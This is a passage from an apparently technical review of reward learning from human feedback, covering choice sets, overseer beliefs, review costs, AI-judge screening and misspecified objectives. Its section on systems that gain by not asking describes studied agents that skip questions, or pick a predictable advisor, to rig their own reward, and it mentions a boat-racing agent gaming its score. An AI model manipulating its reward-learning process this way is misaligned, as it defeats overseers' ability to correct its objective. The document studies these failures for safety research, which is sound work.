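Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. The robot is wrong about the shopper's *choice set*, the set of options they were choosing from.

The same mistake can shift the probability of B in the wrong direction on the lava map. Suppose the overseer's screen cuts off the detour, so they compare the short route with a 6-step route through three lava cells. They pick the short route, which is better under both hypotheses (−4 against −6 under A, −24 against −36 under B). With β at 0.5, this choice should raise the probability of B slightly, to 58 percent, because the short route's advantage is larger under B. If the program interprets the choice as a rejection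 of the detour, it lowers the probability of B to 0.04 percent instead.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in four simulated grids with lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration they could think of, and a robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of options. The researchers calculated how much worse this robot did than one that knew which options the person had considered.

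| Where the best demonstration was | How the two sets were related | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | The robot's set was smaller | 0.04 |
| In both sets | The robot's set was larger | −0.04 |
| In both sets | The sets overlapped | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | The robot's set was larger | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | The sets overlapped | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm, but a few were very harmful. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one that was the longest and had the most lava of any in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that they preferred long routes with lava.

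Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large choice set, since the larger sets did less harm on average. This doesn't help in the example with the cut-off screen, where B still falls to 0.05 percent if the program adds the 6-step route to its list but keeps the detour.

Contrasts have an advantage over demonstrations here because the program itself shows the overseer the options. It only has to make sure that the overseer looks at all of them, whereas a program that learns from demonstrations has to infer what else the person could have done.

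### What the overseer believes about the robot

An overseer may prefer a longer route because they think the robot drives badly. Suppose a 4-step route runs along the edge of the lava without touching it, and an 8-step route stays well away. Under B, the 4-step route is better if the robot steers perfectly. But an overseer who expects a 50% chance of the robot slipping into one lava cell values that route at −4 − 0.5 × 10 = −9, so they pick the longer route at −8. A program that assumes the overseer trusts the robot's steering will treat this choice as a random mistake, or perhaps infer that people dislike driving near lava.

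Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated car, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that watched nothing. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

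The researchers also simulated people judging a robot near a cliff. When the robot never moved at random, it averaged 7.92 points if the judge knew this, but 3.49 if the judge thought it moved at random a tenth of the time. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best result, but when the robot did move at random a tenth of the time, it scored higher with a judge who thought it never did (3.11) than with one who knew (1.47).

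Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of the system's current behavior before asking for their preferences. A designer could otherwise use hand-picked clips to push people toward a particular answer. For a contrast drawn on a map, it might be enough to state how often the robot has recently strayed from its planned route.

Mistaken beliefs can also spoil an objective that someone writes. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed them up, so they reward the wrong switch. Asking them to confirm the reward function doesn't help, because they would approve the wrong one and reject the right one. (A reward for reaching the safe state would work however the switches were wired, so the example depends on rewarding the action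 instead of the outcome.)

Their method therefore asks about outcomes:

1. It finds all the policies that would be best under the person's reward function if the world were as they imagine it.
2. It lists the states that none of these policies visits, which the person may want to avoid, and the states that all of them visit, which the person may want to reach.
3. It looks for a policy in the real world that avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second.
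4. If there isn't one, it asks whether the agent really needs to avoid, or reach, a particular state that stands in the way.

Suppose the lava robot's designer believes a wall keeps the robot away from the lava. The best routes on the map they imagine all avoid lava, so every lava cell goes on the first list, even though the reward function doesn't mention lava. The robot would then take the detour or ask before crossing.

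In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which couldn't ask questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 of the person's expectations. But the simulated people always answered correctly, and the program knew exactly how each person pictured the world. In practice, the program would have to estimate that picture, and any error in the estimate could leave a dangerous state off the list.

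### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

In a 2017 simulation, people watched videos of a robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, although sometimes the hand was only hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what people thought they saw, so that the program learns that grasping is good rather than hovering.

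Their model breaks behavior down into features. A person's score for what they see is:

score = sum over features of (how strongly they believe the feature is present) × (how much they value it)

Lang and Forré apply this to a code reviewer who misses a security hole. Suppose two pieces of code are both valid and both have a hole. The reviewer gives the first 3 points because they don't notice its hole, and the second −7 because they do. A program that correctly models what the reviewer noticed can work out that validity is worth 3 points and a hole −10. A program that treats both holes as noticed has two different scores for the same features, and may settle on their average of −2.

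If the reviewer never notices security holes, a function that rewards them fits the reviewer's scores as well as one that penalizes them. Lang and Forré prove that knowing the reviewer's beliefs removes this ambiguity when those beliefs are varied enough that the features of any behavior can be reconstructed by adding and subtracting the reviewer's beliefs about the examples they saw.

This work is theoretical and includes no experiments on people. The program needs information about what a person noticed, which may be as hard to find out as what they value. Lang and Forré suggest estimating the features and beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

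### Asking about a feature in words

A robot can also tell a person which consideration it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) presents a method for this. In the paper's example, someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or perhaps they were too focused on the cup to think about it.

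The method gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(movement) is proportional to exp(sum over *i* of β*ᵢ* × θ*ᵢ* × φ*ᵢ*)

Here φ*ᵢ* measures feature *i* in the movement, such as the distance from the laptop, θ*ᵢ* is how much the person values that feature, and β*ᵢ* is how consistently they attended to it. If β*ᵢ* is zero, the demonstrations fit any value of θ*ᵢ* equally well. The program then works as follows:

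1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about in this task.
2. The program measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations that either pursued or ignored the feature, and finds the most probable set of neglected features.
4. The robot names these features in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.
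5. The program estimates θ from both sets of demonstrations. In the first set, it gives the neglected features a low β and the others a high one. In the second set, it does the reverse.

Step 3 would not have saved the lava robot, because the lava count never varies on maps without lava.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then requested up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified generally worked better than asking about random ones.

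Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person tried three conditions and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. The participants knew all four goals from the start. The researchers chose the neglected feature, and the robot always named it correctly, so the study tested the robot's request but not its ability to detect neglected features.

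| What people got before demonstrating | Average change in the learned reward's performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A run of the robot's current behavior | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |

On this scale, 1 is the gap between the worst and best test movements. Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the advantage depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. It used the weighting in step 5 only when the robot had named a feature, because the other two conditions didn't indicate what people were attending to. Without that weighting, demonstrations from the feature-naming condition scored −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

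Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations, although the demonstrations did change. People who heard the feature's name concentrated on it and let the other features vary more. They didn't report a significantly lower workload, and only five of the 12 preferred this condition, while another five preferred watching the robot first.

People who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had neglected. Contrasts could run into the same problem, since an overseer may see that a behavior is wrong without knowing why. But participants saw only one run. Seeing two runs that differed mainly in their distance from the laptop might have made the problem clearer, and the robot could also have named the feature.

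### When a system gains by not asking

A robot that gives A and B equal probability takes the detour on the lava map and expects −8 points. If it could first get a perfectly reliable answer, it would take the short route whenever A was right, and its expected total would be the average of −4 and −8, or −6. The question is therefore worth 2 points, or about 1.8 with β at 0.5. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use this kind of calculation to decide when a robot should interrupt a person. The robot asks only if the best available question is worth more than a threshold the designer sets.

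If asking carries no penalty, a question's value can't be negative here, because the robot can always carry on as before. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how a different learning rule removes this guarantee. In the paper's example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks a parent which career to pursue. The researchers model this as a small grid where an agent can collect money or a stethoscope. Money is worth 10 points if banker is the right career, and the stethoscope is worth 1 point if doctor is. Each turn subtracts 0.1 points.

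Suppose both parents would answer "doctor", and the agent can predict this. Its learning rule nevertheless keeps each career at one half until it actually asks. Its options look like this:

- If it asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it takes three turns and gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points.
- If it never asks and goes straight for the money, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points.

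The agent learned to take the money without asking. Judged by the correct objective, it scored −0.1.

An agent with this rule can also choose whom to ask. When the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother before taking the money, although it already knew what she would say. It scored 9.5 points instead of 9.9, because it needed her answer before the money would count in full.

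Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out such behavior to different degrees. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The lava update meets this condition. There is a 55.9 percent chance that the overseer picks the detour, which raises the probability of B to 89.35 percent. Otherwise, it falls to 0.04 percent. B's expected probability is therefore still 50 percent, so the robot can't expect the question to favor either hypothesis.

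That condition isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins instead. Each color still has a 50 percent chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

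The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts the agent can't change, and answers reveal those facts. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into one of this kind by defining the objective through a fixed hypothetical. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximize the reward they would have written down in an hour if they had never switched it on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what they would have written. In the grid, the researchers defined the right career as whatever the mother would say if asked. When both parents favored "doctor", the agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

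Someone has to specify the hypothetical precisely, including what counts as asking. The repair also conflicts with a basic aim of oversight, which is to let people modify the process while the system is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that such a process will almost certainly be riggable.

A wrong model of the overseer can bring the problem back. Suppose overseers tend to pick whichever route is on the left. If the system has learned to predict this but its update rule doesn't account for it, the system can expect to raise the probability of A by putting the short route on the left. Randomizing the positions would remove that opportunity. A designer could also have a separate program choose the questions for their information gain, so that the system whose score depends on the answers doesn't control what the overseer sees.

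## The cost in computing and human attention

A computer first has to work out what the system would do under each rival objective, usually in many situations that nobody will look at. A person then has to read and compare the results, which is often the more demanding part.

### Computing the behaviors

He and Dragan's search solves one planning problem for every sampled objective in every candidate environment. With 100 sampled objectives and 1,000 candidate environments, choosing one question takes 100,000 plans. Methods like Bayesian REX can sample the objectives with little computation, but the search still has to compute all the plans.

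Planning time depends on whether the computer can make many plans at once. On a small rented cloud machine, He and Dragan's planner produced 2.57 driving plans per second one at a time and 157.72 per second in batches of 500. At those speeds, 100,000 plans would take 10.8 hours one at a time or 10.6 minutes in batches. Their search tested 500 objectives in each of 64 environments, which required 32,000 plans and took 4 minutes. Batching worked because simple formulas described the simulated car's motion and rewards, and He and Dragan warn that many planning problems don't allow this. If a system has to learn by trial and error, each hypothesis needs its own training run.

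Language models offer cheaper options. Suppose a designer has 10 hypotheses and wants to search 1,000 prompts for a revealing contrast.

| Method | Preparation | Answers to generate | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a policy for each hypothesis | 10 training runs | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pick the best of 16 answers with 10 reward heads | Train one network with 10 heads | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Steer one model 10 times | Write 10 prompts or derive 10 vectors | 10,000 | 0 |

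Steering takes the least computing here, but it requires a named value for each hypothesis. With more than 16 hypotheses, picking from 16 answers would require generating fewer answers than steering, because all the heads score the same 16.

The figures in the table are for heads that share a network. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that ten separate copies of their reward model would take up roughly 90 GB, while one network with ten heads took up 9.34 GB. Training a single full model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, so training ten would take about three weeks. Training the heads took 7 hours, or at most 58 if we add a full training run for the shared network. Separate models would also raise the scoring work in the table from 16,000 runs to 160,000. Separate models might still be worth using, because mistakes in a shared network carry over to all its heads.

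### Counting the hours

To compare each of *K* behaviors with every other, people must judge *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for ten behaviors and 4,950 for a hundred.

The time a person needs to compare a pair varies about a hundredfold. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people took about 40 seconds to compare two short programs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports about 7 minutes for comparing two long answers to a difficult question about a document. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts took 68 minutes per case to compare two sets of plans and code for testing an AI agent, along with records of the agent's runs. At these speeds, 45 pairs would take 30 minutes for short programs and 51 hours for the agent material.

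Even a single agent run takes a while to review. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts spent about 31 minutes per run on runs that averaged 33 steps. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which one person labeled each run and others checked it in four further rounds. This took 115 minutes of work per run, or $38 at $20 an hour.

For a rough budget, we also need to know how many questions to ask. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) gives estimates from a simulated human-robot system. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10 percent took 958 random questions, 563 questions chosen for information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that concentrates on undecided preferences. The table uses the first two counts.

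| What people compare | Time per pair | 958 random questions | 563 informative questions | Pay for the 563 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 40 seconds | 10.6 hours | 6.3 hours | $88 |
| Long answers | 7 minutes | 111 hours | 66 hours | $917 |
| Agent plans, code and records | 68 minutes | 1,086 hours | 638 hours | $63,800 |

The first two rows assume $14 an hour, the rate paid to people who compared chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). The last row assumes $100 an hour, the low end of the usual range for the paid annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work. Having three people judge each pair would triple the hours and the cost. Real projects may need far more or fewer questions than this one simulation did.

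Well-chosen questions save about 4 hours with short programs and 448 hours with the agent material. Methods that reduce the feedback needed, such as the ensembles that cut it tenfold, therefore matter most when each comparison is slow. When comparisons are quick, searching for questions can take longer than answering them. At He and Dragan's 4 minutes per search, 563 searches would take 37.5 hours, so someone comparing short programs would spend most of their time waiting. The search program could prepare several questions at once, but then it couldn't use the answer to one when choosing the next.

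Any such budget should include a large margin. For *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), researchers expected a survey of 20 simple choices to take 10 minutes, but it took 26.1 minutes on average.

Asking people for their reasons can add a lot of time or very little. The short judgments in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute each, but about 6 minutes when people also talked through their reasoning. CH-Wang and colleagues had people highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick boxes to say why, which raised the time per pair by only 9 percent, from 419 to 455 seconds. They suggest that choosing between two long answers already required people to read closely and think about their preferences. Asking for reasons is therefore probably worthwhile for long contrasts but time-consuming for short ones.

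### Close calls and hidden differences

A program learns little from a question whose answer it can already predict, so it tends to ask about close comparisons. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for asking about pairs whose order is still undecided. Suppose a program estimates that a detour is between 2 and 8 points better than one route, and between 1 point worse and 1 point better than another. The first estimate is less precise, but the detour is better anywhere in that range, so their methods would ask about the second pair next.

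People are least reliable on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. When they had first called one answer much better, they picked the same side 73.9 percent of the time (34 of 46). When they had called it slightly better, they did so 58.6 percent of the time (17 of 29). The samples are small, but the researchers were worried enough to exclude slight preferences from their later tests.

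The information-gain formula that Bıyık and colleagues use gives lower scores to questions that are hard for the person to answer, but it needs a good model of what makes a question hard. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly tied from those that are hard because people don't notice an important difference.

Xing's model lets the rationality parameter β vary from question to question, as a measure of attention. Suppose one behavior is *d* points better than another, and we want at most a 5 percent chance of picking the wrong one. The number of independent votes has to be at least:

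*n* = 1.62 / (β × *d* × tanh(β × *d* / 2))

Tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. With β at 0.5, a gap of 4 points requires at least 2 votes, while a gap of 0.4 points requires at least 82. Collecting 82 votes would be a waste, since a wrong choice adds only 0.4 points of regret.

Suppose instead that the gap is 4 points but the lava is a faint smudge on the map, so β falls to 0.05. The minimum is again 82 votes. In both cases, people pick the better route about 55 percent of the time, and Xing proves that votes alone can't distinguish a small gap from low attention. But here a mistake loses ten times as many points, so a program that skips every question with a nearly even split would skip some of the questions that matter most.

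It may be better to collect fewer votes and help people examine each comparison more carefully. When attention (β) is low, doubling it makes each vote about four times as informative. Giving people three times as long per comparison would therefore yield more information per hour if it doubled their attention.

Uneven attention can also cause behaviors to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose behavior A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time, because C's flaw is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, since B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A only 60 percent. More votes would not fix this, but a designer could catch it by checking the fitted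 ranking against the direct votes between A and B. In real votes on 32 chatbots, Xing found inconsistencies that no single ranking score can explain (p = 0.008), although mixing different voters and prompts could also have produced them.

The interface can record response times automatically, so they provide more evidence with little extra effort. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that combining them with choices worked clearly better than using choices alone on image comparisons. A program would have to allow for each person's usual pace. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories with median times ranging from 108 to 418 seconds, and one unusually fast reader was a professional.

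### Showing people less

A program can group similar behaviors and show one from each group. If a hundred routes fall into five groups, the overseer has 10 pairs to compare instead of 4,950. But grouping can hide an important difference if the measure of similarity ignores it. Suppose the program groups routes by length, and one route in a group of 20 crosses a power cable. If the program shows one route from that group at random, the overseer has a 95 percent chance of not seeing the cable crossing. Showing the most unusual route in each group as well as a typical one would help, provided the program's measure of "unusual" takes cables into account.

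Another way to save time is to show only the point where two behaviors diverge, but this may save less than one would hope because people need context. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, runs of about 8 steps still took 14 minutes, nearly half the time needed for runs four times as long. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), AI judges pointed out suspected errors in agent runs, and people still needed 20 to 30 minutes per run to check them. A short clip can also cut off the consequences. If one agent deletes a backup at step 5 and needs it at step 30, a clip of steps 4 to 8 may make the deletion look like tidying up. The display should therefore include how each run ended.

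The program can also tell people what to look for. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build on their method for finding features that a person neglected while demonstrating a task. The new program treats three groups of features differently:

- If the person attended to a feature, the program keeps what it learned about it.
- If the person neglected a relevant feature, the program discards what it learned and starts afresh.
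- If a language model judges a feature irrelevant, the program assumes its weight is close to zero.

The robot then shows two movements that differ in the neglected features and asks the person to focus on those features. In simulation, the revised starting beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. In a study with people, the revised beliefs and the instructions each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

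The instructions can hide an overseer's objection to anything other than the feature in question. Suppose the overseer is asked about a coffee-carrying robot's distance from a person, but rejects a movement because the mug passes over a laptop. The program counts the answer as evidence about distance from the person, because it is built to treat the overseer as having ignored the laptop. If the language model wrongly labeled a feature irrelevant, the program starts with a low probability that the feature matters and is unlikely to generate a question about it.

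### Knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus its cost. They prove that a program choosing questions by this score should stop exactly when every remaining question's cost exceeds its information gain.

On the lava map, with β at 0.5 and both hypotheses equally likely, the first vote is worth about 0.72 bits. If it goes to the detour, a second independent vote is worth 0.39 bits, and if that also goes to the detour, a third is worth 0.09. A designer who requests another vote only when it is worth at least 0.1 bits would stop after two. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), this rule stopped close to the best moment in four simulated robot environments.

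However, the rule can hide unlikely disasters. The earlier question about power cables was worth only 0.06 bits, so a program with a threshold of 0.1 bits would never ask it. A designer could reduce this risk by measuring a question's benefit in regret avoided instead of bits.

The designer also has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. *Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids this decision by choosing the type of question that yields the most information per unit of response time. The best type depended on the estimated response times. For judging the sentiment of words, a different assumption about these times made it best to show just two words and ask people to pick one.

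Simpler rules for deciding when to ask a human can also miss cases where feedback is needed. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system that requests feedback only when its top two options have similar expected rewards. A robot that is 95 percent sure lava is harmless expects −5 points from the short route and −8 from the detour. If the robot doesn't count a 3-point gap as similar, it drives into the lava without asking. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking only when performance gets worse or stops improving. Under that rule, the boat-racing agent would not have asked for feedback while its score was rising, which is when it was learning to go in circles.

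### Screening by an AI judge

An AI judge can cheaply screen all the contrasts first and send only the promising ones to human reviewers. Grading a long research report in *DRBench Pro* (2026) cost an average of $0.27 in model fees, while *MAADBench* required $38 of human labor per agent run. The tasks differ, but not enough to explain a gap of that size.

AI judges seem better suited to finding differences between answers than to deciding which answer people would prefer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant supplied about 100 of their own past questions, and a chatbot answered each one with and without stored facts about them. A language model then picked the 15 pairs of answers that differed most because of those facts, which was a reasonable way to cut the number of pairs by about 85 percent. But a language model predicted people's clear preferences correctly only 59.6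 percent of the time, while a model trained on such preferences reached 72.8 percent. The untrained model also favored personalized answers much more often than people did. If it had removed every pair it judged to have an obvious winner, it would have removed many cases where people disagreed with it.

Screening also hides from reviewers any errors that the screen misses. Pisupati and colleagues showed people only runs in which an AI judge had flagged an error. People agreed with the strongest judge about the location of roughly 88 percent of the errors it flagged, and about both the location and the reasoning for roughly 65 percent. The researchers chose this design to save time, and acknowledge that it favors precision (the share of flags that are right) over recall (the share of errors that are flagged).

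Suppose 50 of 1,000 contrasts would expose a wrong objective. An AI judge flags 40 of them, along with 95 harmless ones. People now compare 135 pairs instead of 1,000, which saves about 100 hours if the answers are long. But they never see the 10 revealing pairs the judge missed, and they can't tell from the 135 how many there are. They could check a random sample of the 865 unflagged pairs, but a sample of 100 would take nearly 12 hours and have a 29 percent chance of including none of the 10.

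## Wrong objectives that contrasts fail to reveal

If an AI judge screens out a revealing pair, a spot check might recover it. A spot check won't help if the program never generates the behavior that would expose the wrong objective, or if the overseer sees that behavior and still chooses the wrong side.

### A vase on the detour

Suppose someone has left a vase on the detour, and people would subtract 10 points if the robot broke it. Neither hypothesis A (no lava penalty) nor hypothesis B (10 points per lava cell) includes a penalty for breaking the vase. A third route, 10 steps long, avoids both the lava and the vase.

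| Route | Total under A | Total under B | Total under what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route (4 steps, 2 lava cells) | −4 | −24 | −24 |
| Detour (8 steps, 1 broken vase) | −8 | −8 | −18 |
| Long way round (10 steps) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A ranks the short route highest and B ranks the detour highest, so the program shows those two. The overseer prefers the detour, which scores −18 to the short route's −24. With β at 0.5, five votes for the detour reduce the probability of A to about 1 in 40,000. A is wrong, so it should lose probability, but the posterior only compares the hypotheses on the list, so all of that probability goes to B. The program becomes almost certain of an objective that ignores vases, and the robot keeps breaking them. Each trip scores 8 points less than the long way round, which the overseer never saw because it isn't the best route under either hypothesis.

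*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the general problem that a program can track which hypothesis is most likely to be right without checking whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a woman pushes a robot arm to make it stay farther away from her. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from people, so it may change its objective in a way she didn't intend.

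*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates β along with the objective instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's behavior looks nearly random under every hypothesis, the estimate of β is low for all of them, which suggests that the list of hypotheses is missing something. The robot can then treat the person's input more cautiously. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops adjusting its existing weights and starts learning a new feature when the estimate falls below a set threshold.

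This check would probably miss the vase. An overseer with a β of 0.5 picks the detour over the short route 95 percent of the time, which looks like the behavior of someone who wants B. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses even when those hypotheses explain the person's input fairly well. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses gets richer. The only solution they see is to collect much more human input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

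Letting the overseer draw a route may help more than asking them to choose between routes more often. Given that option, they would draw the long way round about 98 percent of the time. If the program treats each drawing as a choice among the three routes, the best-fitting β is 0 under A and about 0.12 under B, so a threshold of 0.2 would catch the problem. It therefore seems sensible to follow some contrasts by asking the overseer to draw a better route, on a map that shows everything in the robot's way.

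A robot that asks about features by name, like the coffee-carrying arm, has the same limitation. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about vases if the list contains only steps and lava. A language model could help write the list and would probably include vases, but it might miss a preference peculiar to one household.

Directing the overseer's attention can even keep the program from asking the right question, because the later method by Merker and colleagues assumes people ignore every feature it doesn't ask about. If the question is about lava, a choice between the detour and the long way round provides no information, since both are free of lava, so the program would not offer that choice. Some participants in the study disliked the restriction. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred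 to balance all the features themselves.

### Ten answers with the same reading

A designer could avoid writing a list of hypotheses by giving a language model the same request several times and treating the different answers as rival interpretations. Some code-generation tools already sample several programs, run them on the same inputs, and ask the user a question if the outputs differ.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether vague requests produce different programs. They used three sets of programming tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made unclear. Three models from 2025 each wrote ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis counted programs as indistinguishable if they gave the same output on every test input. The table shows how often all ten programs for a task were indistinguishable.

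| Unclear descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

For MBPP, a set of 378 short tasks, the figure was between 50.3 and 73.0 percent, depending on the model and on what was wrong with the description. One of the original MBPP tasks was already ambiguous. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text, which could mean the largest integer, the largest number of any kind, or the last item in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests require the largest integer.

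Agreement is harmless when the model settles on the intended reading, as it often did in HumanEval, where the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that make up for some of the missing detail. In the unclear versions of MBPP, the ten programs agreed and were all wrong in 23 to 55 percent of tasks, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the original descriptions. Wrong guesses are understandable when requests are vague or, as some of these were, contradictory. But an overseer can't tell from ten matching answers that the request was vague.

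Richter and Papadakis also simulated a user who answered questions whenever the programs differed. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still well below the 75.8 percent it reached with the original descriptions. In 23 percent of tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything. Other conversations failed because the questions didn't address the main mistake. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an unusual input, the user is asked only about that input. Similarly, an overseer who has to choose between two routes that both break vases is not asked about the vases.

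Drawing more samples helps reveal other readings, but slowly. Even with 25 programs per task, between 23.8 and 61.6 percent of the unclear MBPP tasks produced only one reading. If a second reading appears in 1 percent of answers, the chance of missing it in *k* samples is 0.99ᵏ, which falls to about 5 percent at 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for every MBPP task would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly a dollar per task. They consider this too expensive for routine programming, but it seems cheap for the few instructions that define a system's objective. However, no number of samples will help if the model never produces the reading people intended.

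Alignment training may contribute to the problem. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this training often narrows a model's answers to a small set that people prefer. One remedy the survey lists is asking the model for several plausible answers and the probability of each.

Another approach is to have the model describe the different readings of a request. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations in a single response, with an answer for each. The training rewarded models for covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for leaving out spurious alternatives when it was clear. On conversational questions and on translating requests into a formal language, these models covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did. A designer could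 turn such a list directly into a contrast. However, the training requires examples with several known valid answers, so the models may be less reliable on kinds of ambiguity missing from those examples.

### Situations that never come up in testing

Even a complete list of hypotheses reveals nothing on maps where they all recommend the same route. Suppose two objectives lead to different behavior in 1 of every 10,000 situations. The probability that 1,000 random situations include at least one of these is:

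1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

A tester would need about 30,000 random situations to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that reveals the wrong objective. If a search program could find situations so that 1 in 100 of those tested revealed it, 300 tests would be enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a search of this kind as a way to train agents. Their example is the mouse that may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of every 10,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.0001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average score could easily produce such a mouse.

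*Minimax regret* training replaces the fixed mix of mazes with an opponent. The opponent is a program that looks for mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that minimizes:

largest value over all mixes of mazes Λ of regret(π, Λ)

The proof that this works is short:

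1. The mouse can see the whole maze, so there is a policy that does as well as possible in every maze. Its regret is zero whatever the opponent chooses.
2. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the resulting policy has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. Regret on any later mix of mazes can't be higher than the worst case, so it is also at most ε.

The argument holds no matter how rare the revealing mazes are in the original mix. It assumes a perfect opponent, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if the opponent is imperfect.

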